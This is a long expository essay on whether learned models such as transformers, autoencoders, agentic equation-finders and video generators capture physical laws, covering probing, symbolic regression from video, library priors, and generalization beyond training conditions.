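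Even so, the network may not be calculating force. All the orbits were around the same star, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If a layer contains many different nonlinear functions of position, a probe may be able to combine them into almost any smooth function of position, including one that the network does not use. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network would help show how much of the result comes from this.

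### Readable and used

An older experiment shows that being able to read a quantity from a network establishes little about how the network makes its predictions. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring and considered three methods the networks might use. One combines rates of change from several past moments, one adds up a series of correction terms, and one uses the exact solution. Each method needs its own intermediate quantity. Probes found all three quantities in the same networks, which is unsurprising because the spring's frequency and the time step determine all of them.

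Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also asked whether the quantity accounts for most of the variation in some part of the network, and whether changing it changes the output as expected. They concluded that the networks used the exact solution. But in a simpler task, where the networks had to infer a slope w from examples of y = wx, overwriting the slope worked fully in only 4 of 25 networks and partly in 5 more. Some of the 25 were too small to have a readable slope.

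Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, applied this kind of intervention to conserved quantities. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and found the direction in its internal numbers along which a linear probe reads the energy. The probe was almost perfect, with an R² of 1.00. They then ran the network on one state, but replaced the component along this direction with its value from another state:

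new numbers = old numbers + u × (reading for the other state − reading for this state)

where u is the direction, with length 1. If the network used the energy, its prediction should have shifted towards that of a pendulum with the other state's energy. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. For a planet under inverse-square gravity, where the probe's R² for energy was 0.80, it was −0.02.

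This makes sense, because a network that has the angle and velocity doesn't need the energy to calculate the next state. Liao and Cao also found a correlation of 0.97 when they fitted a new output to the same internal numbers to predict how far the pendulum would swing. They take this as evidence that the training objective decides whether a network uses a quantity. It is weaker evidence than the first result, because an output fitted to a quantity that depends only on energy will respond when someone changes the energy reading. Their method can also miss a quantity that the network stores in several places, because it overwrites only one.

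Force would be difficult to test this way because its components are nearly weighted sums of the network's outputs. Liao and Cao treat such sums, including momentum, separately, because changing one automatically changes the output, whether or not the network uses it. An intervention on the force would therefore be more convincing in an early layer, before the network has computed the next position. In a 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow, Liao and Cao found that swapping a quantity of this kind had almost no effect in the middle of the network but a clear effect near the output.

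### Supplying Newton's laws of motion

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues avoided having to search for a force inside a network by designating one part of the network to represent it. Their data covered 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals over 33 years. The positions came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates them from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they were much less noisy than telescope readings.

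The network takes the displacement between two bodies and returns three numbers, which act as the force of the first on the second. The model reverses their signs to get the force of the second on the first, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds the forces on each body and divides by a learned number to get the acceleration, as in F = ma, so that number acts as the body's mass. The team trained the network on 30 years of accelerations, randomly rotating the whole system to keep the network from depending on a particular direction in space.

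They then ran a symbolic regression on the force function alone. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

force = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation, with a constant G close to the true one. The masses that the network had learned were off by about 9 percent on average. When the team put the formula in place of the neural network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

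The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. With the refitted masses, it predicted the last three years of data as well as Newton's law did with the correct masses. For single ellipses, by contrast, the more Newtonian network predicted worse. One reason for the difference is that the formula is exact and the network with two positions was not. Another is that the moons and planets pull on one another, so their paths are not exact ellipses.

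Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because they had supplied so much of mechanics. They did not supply the inverse square or the product of the masses, so the program did find a law of force, but within a framework that already defined force and mass, and in a part of the network where people knew to look. Vafa and colleagues gave their transformer no such framework, so anyone looking for a force in it must first decide what would count as one.

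## Whether equations can be recovered from video

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from positions that NASA had already calculated. Recovering an equation from video is harder, because a program has to find the variables as well as the equation, and each is hard to judge without the other. If the program succeeds, the objection that a learned model contains no law does not apply to that system, since anyone can read the equation, calculate with it and add terms to it.

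### Programs that received the variables

In the 1970s and 1980s, Pat Langley and co-authors wrote BACON, a program that searched tables of measurements for simple patterns, such as a quantity that stays constant or two that rise together. It could also define new variables from old ones, as Kramer notes. To find Kepler's third law, the program starts with each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and its period, P. These rise together, so it computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

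In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program that built formulas at random from arithmetic operations, functions such as sine, constants and variables, then refined the best ones. According to Physics World's *Algorithm discovers physical laws* (2009), they tested it on masses between springs, a pendulum and a double pendulum. It found Hamiltonians (total energy) and Lagrangians (kinetic minus potential energy) from positions and velocities, and equations of motion when it also had accelerations. It returned about ten candidates of varying complexity, and a person chose among them. But the program was given the variables, and Lipson said people still had to choose the data and the building blocks and interpret the results.

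### An equation inside an autoencoder

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, trained the variables and the equation together. They combined an autoencoder with SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method in which people write down a library of candidate terms and a program looks for a weighted sum of a few of them that reproduces the motion. For a pendulum, the autoencoder's narrow layer holds a single number, z, and the equation starts out as

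z″ = c₁ + c₂z + c₃z′ + c₄z² + … + c₁₁ sin z

The library contains the ten polynomial terms up to third order in z and z′, and also the sine. The training error has four parts:

- the squared difference between each frame and the decoder's reconstruction of it
- the squared difference between the acceleration of z and the value that the equation gives for it
- the same comparison in pixels, between the second derivative of each pixel's brightness and the value that the equation implies
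- the average size of the coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero

For the pendulum, the team weighted them as follows:

error = reconstruction + 0.0005 × (equation error in pixels) + 0.00005 × (equation error in z) + 0.00001 × (average coefficient size)

Nobody has to measure the acceleration of z, because it follows from the frames by the chain rule. If x is the brightness of a single pixel and φ is the encoder, then

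z′ = φ′(x) x′ and z″ = φ′(x) x″ + φ″(x) (x′)²

The same calculation through the decoder turns the equation's value for z″ into a prediction about pixels. Without the comparison in pixels, the network could reduce the equation error just by making z very small.

All the coefficients start at 1. After every 500 passes through the data, the program permanently deletes any term whose coefficient has an absolute value below 0.1. The penalty on coefficients makes the surviving ones slightly too small, so after 5,000 passes the program drops the penalty and trains the remaining terms for another 1,000 passes.

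The team simulated a pendulum that obeys z″ = −sin z, with the unit of time chosen to make g/l equal to 1. They drew its bob as a blurred spot in frames of 51 by 51 pixels. The training data came from 100 random starts, none with enough energy to carry the pendulum over the top. Of ten networks with different initial weights, five found the correct equation, one found a linear oscillator, in which the acceleration is proportional to z, and four found equations with two terms. From the networks with the fewest terms, the team chose the one with the lowest error on separate data, a rule that selects a correct network without using the known equation.

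This result answers the critics' complaint for this simulated pendulum. The encoder and decoder are still black boxes and may fail on unfamiliar images, but Champion and colleagues point out that people can keep the equation's terms and retrain the network on new images.

Choosing the most accurate equation would not always have given the right one. In another test, the team represented the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, as lists of 128 numbers. One network found a seven-term system that takes the original's form after its variables are shifted and rescaled, with coefficients close to the true ones. Networks with ten terms had slightly lower errors, but the team preferred the shorter equations. The results for a simulated spiral wave were less clear. Six networks found a nonlinear oscillation and three found a linear one, with similar errors. All the data came from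 a single run, and both equations may produce the same steadily turning spiral.

The method also needs nearly noise-free frames. At 60 frames a second, estimating a second derivative from three frames turns a random error of 1 percent of full brightness into an error of about 88 times full brightness per second squared. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) adapts the method to noisy and scarce data. According to *MultiEcho* (2026), this version learned gravity from pendulum video. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates noise from signal.

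Equations are also harder to recover when several objects are moving. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that, on simulated images of two independent pendulums, the 2019 method learned only one variable that correlated with a pendulum. Its own method, SPEED-AE, found nearly exact equations for both pendulums, and its forecasting errors were three to four times smaller. However, the images put each pendulum in its own channel, which makes the two easier to separate.

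### Laws from distorted video

In *Symbolic Pregression*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) found laws of motion even when the picture was badly warped. They simulated videos of a rocket moving over a fixed background under five conditions: no force, gravity, a magnetic field, a spring-like force, and a force that grows with the cube of the distance. Their encoder turns each frame into a point, and a small network predicts the next point from the last two.

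Prediction error alone doesn't favour simple variables, and Udrescu and Tegmark found that training usually leads to needlessly complicated ones, so they added a penalty on nonlinear rules of motion. For example, a rocket moving along a line at constant speed obeys

next x = 2 × (current x) − (previous x)

If the network instead measures w = x², with x positive, the rule becomes

next w = 4 × (current w) − 4 × √(current w × previous w) + (previous w)

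Both rules are exact, but only the rule for x is linear, so the penalty favours x. The penalty applies only to the rule of motion, so the encoder can be as complicated as the distortion requires. On warped frames of the rocket in a magnetic field, the network recovered the undistorted coordinates. It also ignored up to ten smaller rockets scattered at random over each frame.

Training with only two latent numbers failed because the randomly initialized encoder folded the plane of positions over itself. Unfolding it would have required moving one part through another, temporarily giving different pictures the same code. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore trained with five latent numbers, which a theorem about knots shows are enough to untangle a surface. They then kept the two directions with the most variation.

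They aligned the five experiments' coordinates and used a symbolic regression program, AI Feynman, to search for equations. They then adjusted the coordinates to simplify the five equations as a set. The program recovered all five laws in the correct form, with a slight error in one constant. For the magnetic field, for instance, it found x″ = y′/3 and y″ = −x′/3. The equation for gravity alone is simplest with one axis along the pull of gravity, but the whole set was simplest with the axes at 45 degrees to that pull. The best coordinates can therefore depend on which systems are described together.

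### Pixel2Phys

The more recent *Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to manage the search. It divides the work among four software agents, which all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. One extracts variables, another fits equations, and a third tests the equations on later frames. A planning agent reads their reports and decides what to change. For example, it can have the equations refitted with fewer terms, or have an autoencoder retrained so that its variables fit the latest equation better. The fitting still uses sparse regression on a library that includes polynomials, sines, cosines and exponentials.

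To track a moving object, a pretrained program outlines it in each frame and records the position of its centre. Li and colleagues tested this method on five simulated motions, fitting an equation to the first 200 steps and predicting 1,000. They compared it with the autoencoder of Champion and colleagues and with Coord-Equ, which also extracts object coordinates before fitting an equation. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction.

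| Simulated motion | Pixel2Phys found all true terms | Wrong terms per run | R², Pixel2Phys | R², Coord-Equ | R², autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | 0 | 0.991 | 0.865 | 0.005 |
| Cubic | yes | 0.39 | 0.989 | 0.263 | 0.072 |
| Circular | yes | 0 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.365 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | yes | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.492 | 0.248 |
| Glider | no | 3.00 | 0.9995 | 0.913 | 0.031 |

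These are good results, but the equations are less exact than the predictions. The equation for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, typically had one extra term. The glider's equation was wrong in every run, even though its predictions were almost perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to complex trigonometric terms. The standard glider equations include a cosine divided by the speed, which no sum of the terms listed in their paper can reproduce exactly.

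The comparison with the autoencoder is also uneven. Pixel2Phys gets its coordinates from an object tracker, while the autoencoder has to learn its own. Before scoring the autoencoder, the team aligned its variables with the true coordinates by Procrustes analysis, which normally allows only shifts, rotations and changes of scale. An autoencoder that learned a correct but curved set of coordinates would still have scored badly.

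The team also simulated four patterns that spread through a plane, such as those of chemical reactions. In these tests the value at each pixel is a physical variable, so the program only has to find the equation. Pixel2Phys had an average error of 0.03 on one pattern and 0.16 on another, against 0.42 and 0.62 for the best of six other methods. On the remaining two, its errors were only slightly lower, at 0.12 against 0.14 and 0.18 against 0.19.

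The real footage consisted of four videos of vortices trailing behind an obstacle and two of an oscillating chemical reaction. Pixel2Phys had lower errors than three other models, including the video generator Wan2.2, whose vortices looked realistic but drifted out of place. But the team fitted Pixel2Phys to each full video and then tested how well it redrew the same video from the first frame. This measures how compactly the equation describes the recording, not whether it predicts anything new. Li and colleagues also report recovering gravitational laws from real videos with noisy tracking.

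### FLARE

Most of these methods assume that the system has no external input. If someone is pushing the pendulum, the same angle and velocity can lead to different futures. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes FLARE, a method for systems with a known external input, such as a motor's force. The encoder receives only recent frames, and the input enters only through the library of candidate terms. The input therefore appears separately in the equation, unlike in an ordinary video predictor, so people can calculate what a different input would do.

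Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on lists of 64 numbers calculated from the state of a simulated system. For a driven pendulum with friction, the learned equation was almost identical to the true one. For an oscillator and a rotating rigid body, the learned equations approximately matched the true ones after a shift and a linear mixing of the variables. Working out that conversion requires the true variables, so it can confirm a known law but can't help interpret an unknown one.

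The three video tests also used simulations, at 32 by 32 or 32 by 96 pixels. Over a full prediction, the pixel error was 10.4 percent for a driven Van der Pol oscillator, 17.5 percent for a vibrating beam and 10.9 percent for the flow behind a moving cylinder. The predicted frames had structural similarity scores of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.88, where 1 means identical images. Only the oscillator had a known short equation for comparison, and FLARE recovered its dynamics.

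Zhu and colleagues compare FLARE with nine other methods on sensor-like data, but report no such comparison for video. The data came from simulations of a heated plate, a robot arm and a building in an earthquake. On kinds of input absent from training, FLARE had the lowest errors for all three, at 3.2, 1.6 and 14.1 percent respectively, compared with 4.5, 1.8 and 15.0 percent for the closest competitors. A version of the sparse-equation autoencoder had an error of 41 percent on the plate, and its predictions diverged on the other two.

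### How much the library supplies

Claims that a program found a law without prior knowledge have drawn objections since Schmidt and Lipson made one. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argue that the program's scoring rule already contained physics. They show that, for systems with more than two variables, the published rule gives every formula the same perfect score, so they infer that the program really used a different one. For a position x with velocity y, their reconstruction rewards a formula f if

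y × ∂f/∂x + y′ × ∂f/∂y = 0

which follows from Hamilton's equations. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the condition can lead to Newton's second law. *Science* rejected their comment.

The objection is weaker than it sounds for a single pendulum. The left-hand side is the rate at which f changes, so the condition only requires f to stay constant. This assumes that something is conserved, without specifying what. Applying the condition to one arm of a double pendulum assumes more, because energy can pass between the arms.

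Champion and colleagues' library is a more direct source of help. The ten polynomial terms and the sine can combine in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, and the video has to determine which combination is right. So the library doesn't give away the whole answer, but somebody had to put the sine in it. Without the sine, the best cubic approximation over a full turn is

z″ ≈ −0.86z + 0.093z³

This equation resembles the true one over the angles in the training videos. After one more full turn, the pendulum hangs straight down again and its acceleration should be zero, but the equation gives about 18. With its threshold of 0.1, the program might also delete the cubic term and leave a linear oscillator, although the network could avoid that by learning z in larger units.

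A library that already contains the right terms can also make success almost certain. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) recovered exact energy formulas for a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. The paper warns that this is not unsupervised discovery, because the regression was given such a library and the true energy as its target.

Broader libraries make it harder to settle on a single equation. If two terms behave almost identically in the data, the program can swap them without changing the fit. The 64-number test of FLARE and the pendulum videos of Champion and colleagues worked partly because someone knew roughly which terms to include. For an air dancer or a flame, people might have to guess the terms.

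### What a language model already knows

A language model brings a less visible kind of prior knowledge, because its training data may include the answer. Li and colleagues accept that simply asking such a model for an equation mainly retrieves what it learned in training, but they say their workflow lets it discover equations beyond its training data. The tests with known answers can't establish this, because the Van der Pol oscillator and the patterns in the field tests are standard examples that were very probably in GPT-4o's training data.

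Some evidence favours Pixel2Phys. Sparse regression, not the language model, calculates the coefficients, and Li and colleagues report that the system stayed more accurate than its competitors when they used smaller models. The language model's knowledge could still influence which terms go into the library and which equation the planner accepts.

Tests on numerical data show how large this effect can be. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) found that errors on textbook equations dropped suddenly, which suggests recall rather than gradual discovery. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports exact recovery of 31 out of 120 equations in one standard collection and treats this as a sign of recall. To reduce recall, it replaces meaningful variable names with neutral labels. *LLM-PDESR* (2026) goes further by testing its method on five newly constructed equations.

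Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested how well language models recall published formulas by describing the input and output variables of 118 scientific problems, without any data, and asking for the formula. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall, reproducing 44 percent of the formulas. The team then built simulators that obey altered versions of published laws and let the models run experiments on them. A model earned half marks for recovering only the published form and full marks for finding every added term. GPT-6 averaged 72 percent, the next best model 59 percent, and the much older GPT-4o-mini 33 percent. The strongest models can therefore find structure that they could not have memorized, though not reliably.

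These models worked with numbers and named variables, but the same test would be easy to adapt to video. Someone could make a video of a simulated pendulum whose restoring force follows an invented formula, then use Pixel2Phys to try to recover the equation. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, and recovering the correct equation would be much stronger evidence of discovery than recovering the equation of another Van der Pol oscillator.

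### Whether any of the equations are new

Language models have produced formulas that aren't in the literature. On real data, Huang and colleagues score a formula at 50 percent if it predicts as well as the best published one. GPT-6 averaged 51 percent, so it must have beaten the published formula on some problems. But the formulas that predicted best were not always physically correct. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

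The equations recovered from video that people could check term by term were already known. The latent equations for the filmed vortices and chemical reactions may be new formulas, but they use variables that a network constructed for those recordings, and there is no established short law to compare them with.

An equation for spreading ink comes closer to a new result. Acosta-Minoli and Sarkar (2026), in *From Video-to-PDE*, filmed a drop of ink in a dish of water for 34 seconds. They measured how dark each point was, u, and how fast the whole plume drifted, **v**. Sparse regression and later fitting gave

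∂u/∂t + **v** · ∇u = 9.005 |∇u|² + 0.666 ∇²u

The last term describes ordinary diffusion, and the term before it depends on how sharply the darkness changes from place to place. The error was 6.2 percent on a later part of the video, which the team also used to choose among models, compared with about 16 percent for drift and diffusion alone.

This equation has a known form. Acosta-Minoli and Sarkar show that a logarithmic change of variables turns it into the ordinary equation for drift and diffusion. Part of the extra term may come from the camera, which records darkness instead of ink concentration. If the light passing through the ink falls off exponentially with concentration, ordinary diffusion produces a similar term in the equation for darkness.

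The coefficients are also unstable. The coefficient of |∇u|² was 0.79 in the first fit, 3.0 after a second stage of fitting and 9.0 in the final equation, and it rose to 34 when the team gave more weight to matching the edge of the plume. The first fit had a negative diffusion coefficient, which would make ink gather instead of spreading. The team had also restricted the library of terms by hand, because the terms in the full version were too similar for the regression to separate. One recording of one drop is not enough to tell which of these coefficients, if any, would describe another drop.

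## Whether learned models hold outside the conditions they were trained on

People expect a law to cover cases nobody has recorded. An experimenter can produce such a case with a filmed pendulum by releasing the rod from a new angle or at a new speed, by changing the picture but not the motion (repainting the wall, for example), or by changing the mechanics with a longer rod or a stiffer bearing. The pendulum equation can handle all three kinds of change, but a learned model can handle one and fail on another.

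### Changing only the picture

Chen and colleagues took networks trained on clean video and added coloured squares or noise to the input frames, which changed only the picture. At one of the strengths they tried, the square covered 16 by 16 pixels, or 1/64 of the frame, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 4 brightness levels out of 255.

When the starting input was disturbed, rollouts through long latent vectors turned into a blur or an empty background, in as little as one pass. Some networks with shorter latent vectors recovered after several bad predictions. Rollouts through the neural state variables did best for every kind and strength of disturbance, probably because four numbers are too few to also encode a disturbance such as a purple square.

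The team scored these rollouts by the reject ratio, the share of frames with no recognisable pendulum. A square that hides half an arm might change the four numbers to those of another state. The network would then draw a sharp pendulum that moves incorrectly, and the reject ratio would not count the error.

Some large video generators also fail when only the picture changes. In the earthquake videos that Li and colleagues used to adapt their six generators, the lamp's support was always in the middle of the frame. When they moved the support 750 millimetres to one side, two generators moved the lamp with it, but the other four drew the lamp too close to the centre, typically by 75 to 288 millimetres.

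Given a photograph of a real lamp, Wan, the most accurate of the six models, made the lamp swing like a pendulum 1.44 to 1.63 metres long. That is close to the 1.41 to 1.57 metres implied by the lamp's geometry in the photograph.

### Adding friction to a learned vector field

*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* is the clearest attempt to change the mechanics of a small learned model. To imitate friction, the team took the learned vector field F over the state variables V, found the point V₀ where the system hangs at rest, and added a pull towards it:

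dV/dt = F(V) − γ(V − V₀)

The number γ sets the strength of the pull. The team used 1 for the single pendulum and the mass on a spring, and 4 for the double pendulum. They followed the altered field from random starting states and decoded the results into video. All three systems settled to rest, and did so faster when γ was larger. The frames looked plausible, although no training video showed this behaviour. The team did not compare them with film of a real pendulum with extra friction.

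For small swings, we can calculate what the comparison would show, because the added pull has the same form in any smooth set of variables near the resting point. In terms of the angle and angular velocity of the simulated pendulum, the altered equations are

dθ/dt = ω − γθ

dω/dt = −29.4θ − γω

Real friction would change only the second line, because ω is by definition the rate at which the angle changes. Combining the two lines gives

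θ″ = −(29.4 + γ²)θ − 2γθ′

The last term is ordinary friction, but the γ² term acts like extra gravity. With γ at 1, gravity is only about 3 percent too strong, which is too little to notice in a video. With γ at 4, it is 54 percent too strong. The altered pendulum keeps its original frequency, whereas a real one with the same friction would oscillate about a third more slowly. For larger swings, the effect also depends on which variables the network learned.

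Someone can alter the learned field F to produce new mechanics, but they need theory to choose the right change. For example, halving F everywhere would give the pendulum the timing of a rod four times as long. Nothing in the field indicates this, and the decoded picture would still show the short rod.

The paper also gives two conditions for trusting its conclusions about long-term behaviour. The videos must cover enough states at a high enough frame rate, and the system must be structurally stable, meaning that a small change to its equations doesn't alter its general behaviour. A frictionless pendulum fails the second condition because even slight friction turns its closed loops in state space into inward spirals. A small error in the learned field can do the same.

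### Speeds missing from the training videos

Video generators had discouraging results in a controlled study of new starting conditions. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators from scratch on simulated balls, so that no earlier training could affect the outcome. Each generator received three frames and produced the rest of a 32-frame video. In the simplest task, a ball moves at constant speed, and the same law holds at every speed.

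Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos, a video generator with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012. This is close to perfect, because measuring velocities from the true videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. For a smaller generator, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

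Kang and colleagues then trained a generator on balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 units or at 3.75 to 4.0, and tested it on a ball moving at a speed between those ranges. The generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the speeds in the training videos, although nothing had pushed it. When the gap between the two ranges was narrower, most of the predictions were correct.

Researchers call it "case-based" generalization when a video generator imitates the training example most like the new case. One generator, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed the direction of a slow ball moving right. In another test, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares. As soon as the generator began producing frames itself, it turned a blue ball into a square and a red square into a ball, and it did so in all 1,400 tests.

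The generators were much better at handling new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, which gives 70 combinations, and kept 10 for testing. When the generators were trained on 6 combinations, 67 percent of the test videos looked physically wrong to human judges. The share fell to 18 percent with 30 combinations and 10 percent with 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

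### Generators with broader training

The six generators that Li and colleagues adapted had already trained on other video, and they extrapolated better. The simulated lamps used for training had equivalent lengths (the lengths that set their natural periods) of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Li and colleagues tested the generators on lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated the pendulum length that would produce each generated swing. For Wan and two other generators, the calculated length fell outside the training range on the correct side in every test. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3 percent. Copying the nearest training length would have given an error of 14 to 17 percent, so Wan's result is evidence against case-based imitation.

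Li and colleagues also trained two networks on the same lamp videos without earlier video training. The networks' accuracy within the training range was a poor guide to their accuracy outside it. They had about half of Wan's error on ordinary test cases, but they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests. When the scene contained three lamps, the networks merged them into one in the middle.

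Wan's earlier training makes its success harder to interpret. The general video collection used in that training probably included many hanging objects, so it may have covered lengths missing from the lamp videos. Wan's success may therefore reflect either a learned law or a wider range of examples.

Large swings give better evidence that a model has learned a law, because only 1 percent of the two-second training segments had a swing beyond 45 degrees. A real pendulum takes 7.1 percent longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10. Given two seconds of a true swing, five of the six generators reproduced most or all of this lengthening. To check that the generators weren't copying the timing from those two seconds, Li and colleagues replaced the true swing with a false one whose period didn't depend on its size. On a scale where 0 is no lengthening and 1 is the correct amount, the scores fell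 by only 0.02 to 0.20.

The generators also followed changes to the earthquake. When Li and colleagues halved the shaking, switched it to another record or stopped it halfway through a video, Wan responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

Sudden events were harder. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on several systems, including a rocking block that loses speed each time it hits the floor. In the generated videos, the block lost less than a third as much speed as it should have. Friction also depended on how they ran the software. Wan makes a long video in overlapping pieces, and keeping fewer frames from each piece could make the lamp's swing die away up to twice as fast. In a physical law, friction doesn't depend on how the calculation is divided, although a crude numerical simulation can have the same fault.

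### Filmed experiments and accidents

Most comparisons of current generators use benchmarks that test many kinds of motion at once. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced one called Physics-IQ, which contains 66 filmed experiments, such as falling dominoes. The team performed each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A generator has to continue the video for five seconds, and a program compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated video and the real recording. Because even a real experiment never repeats exactly, the generator's score is measured against how closely the two real takes match. VideoPoet had the best score on the first leaderboard, 29.5 percent (*Physics IQ Benchmark*).

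That score is now out of date, and an audit has also changed how the benchmark works. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of the 198 test prompts were unclear and 59 of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both and introduced a score for each video:

score = average of four ratios, each at most 1

Each ratio compares the generated video with the second real take. If the moving areas in the two real takes overlap by 0.6, and those in the generated video and the first take overlap by 0.3, the overlap ratio is 0.5.

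The corrections changed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs among six generators. Wan 2.2 had ranked first under the original rules. Under the new ones, Grok Imagine Video and Hunyuan took the top two places, followed by Wan 2.2, Cosmos 3 Nano, Sora 2 and P-Video. Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so researchers may have to repeat their measurements of what a commercial generator can do.

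The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* reports that commercial systems, including Sora 2, had a wide lead on another benchmark, WorldReasonBench, although all of them had trouble with logic. But on the corrected Physics-IQ, Sora 2 finished behind three generators that anyone can download. WorldReasonBench tests whether a video reaches the right outcome in a plausible way, whereas Physics-IQ compares the movement with a recording, so a generator can do well on one and badly on the other.

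Neither benchmark cleanly tests whether a model holds outside its training conditions, because the generators may have trained on similar scenes. Accidents are a better test, since they obey the same mechanics as everything else but are much rarer on film than successful actions. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 video segments of mishaps, such as a child starting to stumble, and cut each at the point where the accident became unavoidable. When generators continued the segments without further guidance, they tended to turn the scene back into a routine one.

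The continuations came closer to the real accident when the generators also received a written forecast from a language model that was given only the earlier part of the video. The earlier frames must therefore have contained useful warning signs that the generators didn't use by themselves. Laws of motion apply equally to common and rare outcomes. The generators' failure to use the warning signs fits the conclusion of a survey, *World Models* (2026), that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

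### Clouds in a warmer climate

This question matters in practice to climate scientists, who want predictions for a climate that nobody has recorded. Their models divide the atmosphere into cells that are usually far too large to show individual clouds, so the models use simplified formulas for the effect of the clouds in each cell. Some teams have replaced these formulas with neural networks. In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021), the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that this makes the predictions less reliable. The old formulas represent physical processes, if only indirectly, while the networks represent none, and Kawamleh thinks this is why the networks generalize badly.

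In 2018, Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine trained a network on a detailed simulation of clouds, and it reproduced the simulated climate well. It failed when they made the sea surface 4 degrees warmer. After training on both the original and the warmer climate, it also worked for temperatures in between. The generators that Kang and colleagues trained could similarly fill a narrow gap in their training data but failed outside its range.

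Later work suggests the choice of variables is part of the explanation. In *Climate-invariant machine learning* (2024), Tom Beucler and colleagues converted a network's inputs into quantities whose range changes little as the climate warms. For example, they replaced the amount of water vapour in the air with relative humidity, that amount as a share of the most the air can hold. Air can hold about 7 percent more vapour for each degree of warming, so 4 degrees can raise the amount by nearly a third, well beyond the values in the training data. Relative humidity still mostly lies between 0 and 100 percent. Networks trained on one climate with such inputs did much better in a warmer one.

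The networks still contained no explicit account of how clouds form, so the lack of one can't fully explain the earlier failures. But Kawamleh could fairly reply that people chose relative humidity because they understood that clouds form when it reaches about 100 percent. A network trained on video has to find such variables itself, and minimising prediction error doesn't favour variables that will stay within the range seen in training when conditions change.

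### Newtonian mechanics near the speed of light

Kang and colleagues expect a model that has learned a true law to make reasonable predictions "under any circumstances". Newton's mechanics doesn't meet that standard. It underestimates an object's momentum by about 0.5 percent at a tenth of the speed of light, and by about half at 87 percent. If a model had to work under all conditions to count as physics, Newton's laws would not count either.

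Newton's mechanics also has a limited range, which is a good reply to the demand that a theory hold everywhere, but it fails differently from the learned model. Its predictions get steadily worse as speed increases. The generator with a gap in its training data worked for slow and fast balls but failed for those in between, because its limits depended on which videos it happened to be trained on. Newton's laws also turned out to hold far beyond the pendulums and planets people had studied by 1687, including for bodies not yet discovered.

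Historically, people have been only partly able to state a theory's range in advance. Newton had no way of knowing that his laws would fail near the speed of light, and physicists worked out the size of the error only after Einstein had a better theory. When Le Verrier found in 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's law of gravity, he proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was the cause, because he had no reason to think the law had reached its limit.

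People can state a theory's assumptions in advance. The pendulum equation assumes a rigid rod, constant gravity and no friction, and someone can check each of these before using it. Sometimes they can also calculate the error from a simplification without filming a pendulum. The small-swing formula gives a period that is too short by a fraction of about θ²/16, where θ is the maximum angle of swing in radians. That is less than 1 percent at 20 degrees and about 7 percent at 60.

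A learned model can have a stated range too, if people know its training data. When Kang and colleagues left a block of speeds out of their collision videos, the generator did well on missing speeds that lay between the training speeds and badly on speeds outside the training range. They could draw that boundary because they knew speed was the variable that mattered. With commercial generators, outsiders usually don't even know the training data. So when Peddi and colleagues call accidents "out-of-distribution", they mean only that accidents depart from routine, not that the generators never trained on any.

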